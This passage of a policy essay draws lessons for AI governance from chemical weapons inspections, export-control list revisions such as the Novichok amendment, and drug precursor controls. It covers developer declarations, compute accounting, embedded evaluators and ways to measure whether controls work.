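Routine inspectors visit only declared sites. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the declared weapons, but it could never confirm that the declaration was complete. Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave inspectors wider access. In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general reported that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme. His staff had visited 20 of them in a year, and the authorities had handed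 over 34 boxes of documents.

The treaty provides for challenge inspections in such cases. Any member that suspects another of a violation can demand a short-notice inspection on the suspected state's territory, and that state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. As of October 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that made the accusation would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence, and it would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

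This record complicates a lesson drawn for AI in *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compared five security arrangements and concluded that verification is essential. The paper includes the power to carry out challenge inspections among those that "played crucial roles". That power has gone unused, and although it may still deter violations, nobody can measure how much.

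Their comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, is stronger. The Soviet Union joined that treaty and ran a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people. Outsiders learned of its scale from two defectors, who left in 1989 and 1992. But inspectors do not remove the need for informants. Nuclear inspectors had the power to visit Iran, but an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. Protecting AI company employees who report undeclared projects might therefore reveal more than an extra inspection would.

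### No inspectors for exports

The export-control groups have no inspectorate like the OPCW's. Wasil and colleagues note that the Wassenaar Arrangement has no formal inspection or enforcement powers, and the Australia Group has none either. Each government checks its own exporters, and other members have to trust the result.

A government can inspect a shipment of machine tools, but software may cross a border without officials noticing. A 200-gigabyte model file takes about 27 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the sender encrypts it, the transfer looks much like a company's nightly backup. Officials then depend on the exporter's own records, a tip from an employee or the discovery of the file at its destination.

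It is easier to watch where the file leaves from. A developer can limit how fast data flows out of the computers that hold its weights. At one megabit per second, the same file would take more than 18 days to send, which gives security staff time to notice. An inspector could check that the limit exists and works, but only at a developer that wants to keep its weights secret, and the limit would not stop a developer from sending them deliberately.

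### What an AI developer could declare

Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors for an AI agreement might need access to code and data centres. They also mention hardware that would alert an authority when it detects unauthorised code or network traffic. A developer could make four kinds of declaration that somebody else could check, at least in part:

| Declaration | What an inspector could compare it with | What could stay hidden |
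|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chip inventories, job logs and electricity use | Runs in undeclared or rented data centres |
| Results of hazard tests | Full records of the tests and a repeat by outside testers | Capabilities that nobody elicited |
| Security of weights | Access logs, limits on outgoing data and a staged break-in | A copy that somebody took before the inspection |
| Incidents | Internal alerts, staff interviews and reports from victims | Misuse that neither the developer nor the victim noticed |

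Training runs come closest to the chemical model, because an inspector can draw up a balance of computing power. Take an invented company with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running all year at 40 percent of their rated speed, they can perform about 1.25 × 10^26 operations. The company declares one training run of 6 × 10^25 and says that serving customers took 4 × 10^25:

1.25 × 10^26 − 6 × 10^25 − 4 × 10^25 = 2.5 × 10^25 operations unexplained

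The difference is two and a half times the EU's threshold for notifying a model, so the inspector has good reason to ask for the job logs, although small experiments, failed runs or idle chips could account for it. The balance does not show what the declared model learned.

Developers will object that inspectors could see trade secrets. The chemical industry had the same worry, so the treaty lets the inspected state manage access. According to Wasil and colleagues, concern about proprietary information also contributed to the United States' decision to reject an inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001. The American ambassador also argued that a violator could hide its work at sites that did not have to be declared. An AI agreement would have to address both objections. Model weights need particular care, because an inspector who copied them would cause the kind of leak that the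 inspection was meant to prevent.

### Powers and pledges so far

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

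The EU AI Act lets the Commission test a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to establish it, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. This is closer to a challenge inspection than to the OPCW's routine visits, because something has to prompt the test and the Act does not set up yearly site visits. But the Commission can decide to test a model on its own, while a challenge inspection requires one government to accuse another.

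The US state of Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers. How useful an audit is depends on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who checks a company against its own safety framework can find broken promises, but a company that promised very little will pass easily.

Developers have also offered to let outsiders work inside their companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to admitting them regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match this commitment.

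The START I treaty, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, is a precedent for such evaluators. Inspectors stayed at certain missile sites around the clock and examined every vehicle and container large enough to hold a controlled item. Its successor, New START, dropped the permanent presence. Wasil and colleagues suspect this was because of cost and greater trust.

Permanent presence suits AI better than a 24-hour visit because developers change their models between releases and use them internally before anyone outside can test them. It is also more practical for AI than for chemicals, since evaluators would cover only a handful of frontier firms, compared with 4,441 inspectable multi-purpose plants. But START inspectors worked for the other party to the treaty, which guaranteed their access. An evaluator whose access depends on a company's pledge is in a weaker position, particularly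 if the company can choose its evaluators, end their contracts or stop them from telling a government what they saw.

### A new use without a conversion

A factory manager who wants to switch from pesticides to sarin has to buy unusual precursors, protect the workers and probably replace equipment that the ingredients would corrode. This takes time, and it leaves traces in purchase records, pipes and waste. An inspector may find some of these traces even after production has stopped. The OPCW's working group warned that cloud laboratories could weaken these signs.

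A user can ask a general-purpose model to repair a program and, in the next message, to attack one. This requires no new equipment and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an inspector could not tell from the weights how the model had been used.

A provider that runs a closed model can keep records of requests, which are the closest equivalent to chemical residue in a plant's pipes. An inspector could read a random sample, but harmful requests are so rare that the sample would probably contain only innocent people's private conversations. The inspector would learn more by planting test requests and checking whether the provider's monitoring catches them and how quickly staff respond.

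Further training is more like converting a plant, since it takes data, chips and some time. It can also be small enough to go unnoticed among ordinary computing jobs and to fall below a declaration threshold set for large training runs. People who download published weights can do this training on rented or private machines, and they keep no records that an inspector has a right to see. Inspectors therefore have to finish checking those models before the weights are released.

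## Revising lists and measuring what they achieve

Inspectors and licensing officers must use the list in force, even when it is years behind the technology. How quickly governments can change a list depends largely on what happens when one of them objects.

### Changing the Convention's schedules

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can propose a change to its schedules. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* treats this as a technical change, which is much easier to make than an amendment to the treaty itself. A single vote against an amendment defeats it. A technical change goes through these steps:

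1. The member sends its proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who passes it on to all members and has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
2. The Executive Council has 90 days to recommend for or against the change. It decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.
3. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved.
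4. If a member does object, the Conference of all members decides at its next session.
5. The change takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies members of the approval, unless the Council or the Conference chooses a different period.

Without an objection, this takes about a year. An objection adds months but is not a veto, because the Conference can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus.

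### The Novichok amendment

OPCW members had never added a chemical to the schedules before the Novichok attack in Salisbury on 4 March 2018, Chemistry World reports. The OPCW confirmed the identity of the nerve agent in April, and a second exposure in nearby Amesbury in June killed a British woman, Dawn Sturgess. On 16 October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1.

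The Council recommended their proposal on 14 January 2019, the last day allowed. Russia had meanwhile proposed five families of its own. CBW Events, which reports on OPCW meetings, says that both proposals covered the Salisbury agent, but that delegations questioned whether Russia's fifth family met the criteria. The Council did not adopt the Russian proposal. On 9 April, five days before the deadline, Russia objected to the Council's decision on the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to its decision on the Russian one.

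Both proposals therefore went to the Conference in November. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the decision on the Western proposal, and OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) says that members adopted both proposals by consensus. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date the changes took effect, 27 months after the attack.

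| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the attack to a proposal | 4 March to 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| From the proposal to the Conference's decision | 16 October 2018 to 27 November 2019 | 407 |
| From the decision to its taking effect | 27 November 2019 to 7 June 2020 | 193 |

If nobody had objected, the Western proposal would have taken effect around October 2019, so Russia's objection delayed it by about eight months. National procedures can add more time. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes took effect for Canada, even though Canada was one of the three countries that proposed them.

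The 27 months also leave out the years before the attack. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, spoke publicly about the new agents in the early 1990s and published structures for them in 2008. By then, a decade before the Salisbury attack, governments had the information they needed to list the agents, but nobody proposed an entry until after the attack.

The delay did limited harm because the general purpose criterion already made the attack illegal. Until 2020, members lacked only the declarations and transfer limits that come with Schedule 1. Listing an AI model late would leave a larger gap, since no treaty bans the harmful use of a model, whether or not it is listed.

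### Consensus at Wassenaar

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide by consensus at a plenary, normally each December, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The Arrangement has no equivalent of the Conference's two-thirds vote. A missed meeting can also slow the work. Because of the pandemic, the plenary at the end of 2022 was the first since 2019, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022).

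Russia has reportedly used Wassenaar's consensus rule to block new entries. Bromley and Brockmann cite a report that it vetoed new control list categories in 2023, and SIPRI wrote in June 2026 that members had failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. Wassenaar's deliberations are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how Russia argued or whether other members also had doubts.

Members still agree on less contentious changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that in December 2025 they updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

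Under a consensus rule, a single member can block a new entry or keep an outdated one on the list. Governments would have to revise an AI entry in both ways, adding new capabilities and raising old thresholds as ordinary products passed them. The United States had to raise the thresholds in its computer controls repeatedly in the 1990s, and a president could do so alone.

The Australia Group also works by consensus, but Russia is not a member. The group has recently tightened its control on machines that build DNA and RNA. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that the group's entry used to cover machines that could make continuous chains of more than 1,500 bases, and now covers those that can make more than 500, whatever their error rate. The group also added a chemical weapons precursor to its list. Its members share a narrower purpose than Wassenaar's, which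 probably helps them agree as much as Russia's absence does.

### Adding items without Russia

Governments that could not get an item onto Wassenaar's list began to control it themselves. In 2024 the United Kingdom and the United States each added entries for quantum computers, semiconductor technology and advanced 3D printing. The American rule included a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to adopt them.

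The United Kingdom keeps national entries like these in a separate schedule. Its consolidated list has a code letter beneath each entry from an international regime, such as W for Wassenaar, so exporters can see which controls other countries are likely to share.

The European Union's common list could legally include only items that member states had made an international commitment to control. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed that member states jointly commit to control the items that Wassenaar could not adopt, so that the Commission could then add them to the list. Member states first made such a commitment on 23 May 2025. The resulting entries have numbers in a new 500 series, which distinguishes them from the regimes' entries.

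A second group took effect on 20 November 2026. It covers more chips and chipmaking equipment, and items such as technical databases for equipment that counters roadside bombs. One new entry covers data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,600 to 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Nvidia's A100, which the United States had controlled four years earlier, falls in this range. The National Law Review describes no entry for AI models in either group.

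EU sanctions ban the sale to Russia of anything on the common list, so each addition to the list also extends the ban. Blocking an item at Wassenaar has therefore not stopped the EU from banning its sale to Russia.

A single EU country can act sooner than the whole Union by adopting national controls. Since 2021, other member states have been able to require licences on the basis of that country's list. Bromley and Brockmann call these "transmissible controls". The Commission publishes the national lists together so that other governments can use them, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

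This route has been faster than the normal one. The second group of EU-only items took effect about seven months after member states reported their commitments, while Wassenaar's changes of December 2025 took almost a year to reach the EU list. Part of that wait is the period in which the European Parliament and the Council can object. The Commission adopted its 2025 update on 8 September but could not publish it until 14 November (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026).

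The risk is that the lists drift apart. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes a growing number of states adopting controls on items that members had discussed at Wassenaar, so these controls at least started from a shared technical discussion. SIPRI is more worried about controls that governments use to pressure each other. It says the United States has used its controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China, and China has used its own to respond to American restrictions and tariffs. It also reports that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. If the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, stays away from the technical work, other members will find it hard to write a credible AI entry.

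A coalition could still adopt one without waiting for Russia. It would have to do without China too, along with that country's open-weight developers.

### Twenty-seven months in AI

Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), put the doubling time for the length of task that AI models can complete at roughly four months. Length here has the same meaning as in METR's time horizons. If that rate held for as long as the Novichok amendment took, the growth would be:

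2^(27/4) ≈ 108

If a model could do an hour's work at the start, its successors could do 108 hours' work, nearly three working weeks, by the time an entry took effect. The table also gives the growth for slower rates and shorter procedures.

| Doubling time | 27 months (Novichok) | 12 months (Wassenaar to EU law) | 7 months (EU-only items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Anthropic) | 108 times | 8 times | 3.4 times |
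| 4.7 months (AISI, security tasks, February 2026) | 54 times | 5.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 7 months (METR, 2019 to 2025) | 14 times | 3.3 times | 2 times |

The trend may not last, because developers could run short of chips, money or useful training methods. Its most recent part is also poorly measured, since METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The trend also tracks how long tasks are rather than how dangerous they are. A government writing a list entry for help with nerve agents would need to know the rate at which that particular ability was changing, which may be faster or slower than the trend.

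Even at the slowest rate in the table, though, the length of task that models can complete would double during the quickest of the three procedures. Officials would have to write the entry for models that do not exist yet, or give an agency the power to adjust it between plenaries. The second note in the American entry for model weights was meant to adjust that entry automatically.

### Iraq and Syria after controls began

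Updating a list is worth the effort only if the list achieves something. For chemical weapons, the best evidence of what lists achieve comes from inspectors and historians who later reconstructed where two governments got their supplies.

Iraq kept making chemical weapons after governments began to restrict precursor exports in 1984. It later told UN inspectors that it had produced about 3,850 tonnes of chemical agents between 1981 and 1991, most of it after 1984. In *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors* (2008), Jonathan Tucker describes how Iraq relied on brokers and front companies as buying directly became harder. One of these brokers, Frans van Anraat, sold Iraq thiodiglycol. Iraq also built plants near Fallujah to make its own precursors, though it apparently still needed some imports when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

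The controls seem to have made Iraq's programme more complicated and probably more expensive without stopping it. Brokers take a margin, and precursor plants cost money and take years to build. Nobody knows how much more Iraq would have produced with open access to suppliers.

American-led investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had not resumed chemical weapons production after 1991. This is not good evidence that export controls worked, because Iraq had also lost a war, bombing had damaged its plants, inspectors had destroyed its stocks and a UN embargo had restricted nearly all its trade.

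Syria obtained some of the ingredients for its chemical weapons when export controls were just beginning. In July 2014 the British foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that British companies had exported several hundred tonnes of a likely nerve agent precursor to Syria in 1983, and more chemicals in the following three years. He thought it likely that Syria had used them in its weapons programme.

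Later sales show how hard it is to judge a licensing decision afterwards. Between 2002 and 2006, Germany licensed the export to Syria of more than 100 tonnes of chemicals that have civilian uses but can also help make sarin. The German government said in 2013 that it had no evidence of their use in weapons. Either the system worked as intended and enabled ordinary trade, or it let the chemicals reach the weapons programme even though officials had checked the buyers.

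Nearly three decades after the first controls, Syria still had a large stockpile to declare, and its declaration was incomplete. The Australia Group noted in June 2026 that the OPCW had made a "significant discovery" of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment there. Controls on new purchases do not affect stock that a government already has, and similarly would not affect model weights that have already been downloaded.

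These two cases are a biased sample because both governments were determined to have chemical weapons. States that gave up because they could not easily buy the ingredients would have left little for inspectors to find. The cases therefore show that export controls can fail to prevent a programme, but not how often controls succeed.

### A measured effect: methamphetamine

Drug precursors offer better data because the market is large and monthly records cover it. In the 1990s, the main precursors of methamphetamine were ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, dual-use chemicals found in cold and asthma medicines. A US law that took effect in 1994 ended an exemption for ephedrine tablets, and in May 1995 federal agents shut down two large suppliers that together may have provided more than half of the precursors used by methamphetamine producers nationwide.

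In *The War on Drugs* (2009), the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia measured the results of the shutdown by comparing the months before and after it. They used federal records of drug purchases and seizures, and hospital data from California.

| Measure | Immediate change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 percent | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
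| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50 percent | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35 percent | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

The shutdown had a large but temporary benefit. At the lowest point, half as many people needed hospital care. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

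The study measures the effect of losing two dominant suppliers more than the effect of a list. Enforcement agents could disrupt the supply so much because two companies handled so much of it. A control on the best AI chips has a similar advantage because few companies make them, but a control on models has this advantage only while few developers hold the best weights.

Later American controls had much weaker effects on drug use. From the mid-2000s, states and then Congress restricted shop sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg estimated in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2014) that the state rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent, but they found no evidence that consumption changed. Fewer home laboratories still meant fewer fires and poisoned houses, but large producers, many in Mexico, could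 supply the users.

An official would have judged this a success by counting only laboratories but a failure by counting only users. AI controls can be misjudged in the same way, because a rule on model weights might reduce the number of domestic companies offering a hazardous capability while the same people get it from foreign models.

### Substitutes

Producers of illegal drugs can also change the ingredient. Some makers of amphetamine and methamphetamine switched to unlisted chemicals that they could easily turn into a listed one. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs added one such substitute, APAAN, to its list of controlled precursors in 2014. Traffickers then moved to a closely related chemical, APAA, which the Commission added in 2019, and then to another, MAPA, which it added in 2020.

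In March 2024 the Commission changed its approach and listed two groups of closely related amphetamine-type precursors, 16 chemicals in all, together with two fentanyl precursors. Some of the 16 had few or no known legitimate uses, so listing them before they became common placed little burden on industry. The group listings resemble the family entries in the chemical weapons schedules.

Listing a group of related chemicals removes the nearest substitutes, but producers can still look for others outside the group. The method works best when the alternatives are few, share a structure and have little legitimate trade. Substitutes for a controlled AI model do not have these features. A user might turn to another developer's open model, a smaller model with extra training, or several models that each do part of the task, and each of these options has millions of ordinary users. Switching is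 also quicker, because a drug producer needs a new supplier and a new recipe, while someone using an AI model may only have to change a line of code.

### What would count as success for AI

Delaying a weapons programme or making it more expensive is easier than preventing it, and a government should decide which it wants before adopting a control. One successful attack will look like proof of failure if the government promised prevention, but a government that promises only delay has to explain how it will use the time.

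Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and maintainers with early access can fix 100 a month. An equally capable open model appears after four months. By then the maintainers have fixed 400 flaws, and attackers can use the open model to look for the other 600. If a control delays the open model by three more months, the maintainers fix 700 flaws and only 300 remain. The control has halved the number of flaws attackers can find, even though they eventually get the same model.

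The same control achieves nothing if the maintainers cannot use the new model or do not install the fixes. It can do harm if foreign maintainers must wait months for a licence. For biological weapons, the extra time would help only if someone used it to improve defences such as DNA order screening or vaccine production, which take much longer to build than a software fix.

A regulator could adapt the three main measures in the 1995 methamphetamine study:

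| Methamphetamine | AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Price | What a restricted buyer pays for a fixed amount of work from the best model or chips it can get | Buyers on illegal markets hide their prices |
| Purity | How far that buyer's best model trails the best controlled one on the hazardous task | Tests may miss what either model can do |
| Hospital admissions | Attacks in which investigators find that a model gave important help | Serious attacks are rare and their causes are hard to establish |

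The first two would show delay and cost. The third comes closest to measuring prevention, but a few years without an attack would be weak evidence, because there might have been none anyway.

Normal variation makes small effects hard to detect. The average gap between open and closed models has changed by about a month with no control on weights in force, so a regulator could not attribute a one-month increase to a new control. A lasting increase from four months to eight would be much stronger evidence that the control worked, especially if the gap stayed the same for capabilities the control did not cover.

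The regulator would also have to count the control's burdens, such as refused sales, legitimate users who lost access and security teams that waited for licences. These are easier to document than attacks that the control prevented, and this imbalance could bias a review against the control. Deciding in advance how long a control must delay restricted buyers would reduce that bias. For example, a government could let an entry expire after a year unless it had delayed these buyers' access to the listed capability by at least six months. To estimate that delay, officials need to start measuring before the control takes effect how long these buyers wait to get such capabilities.
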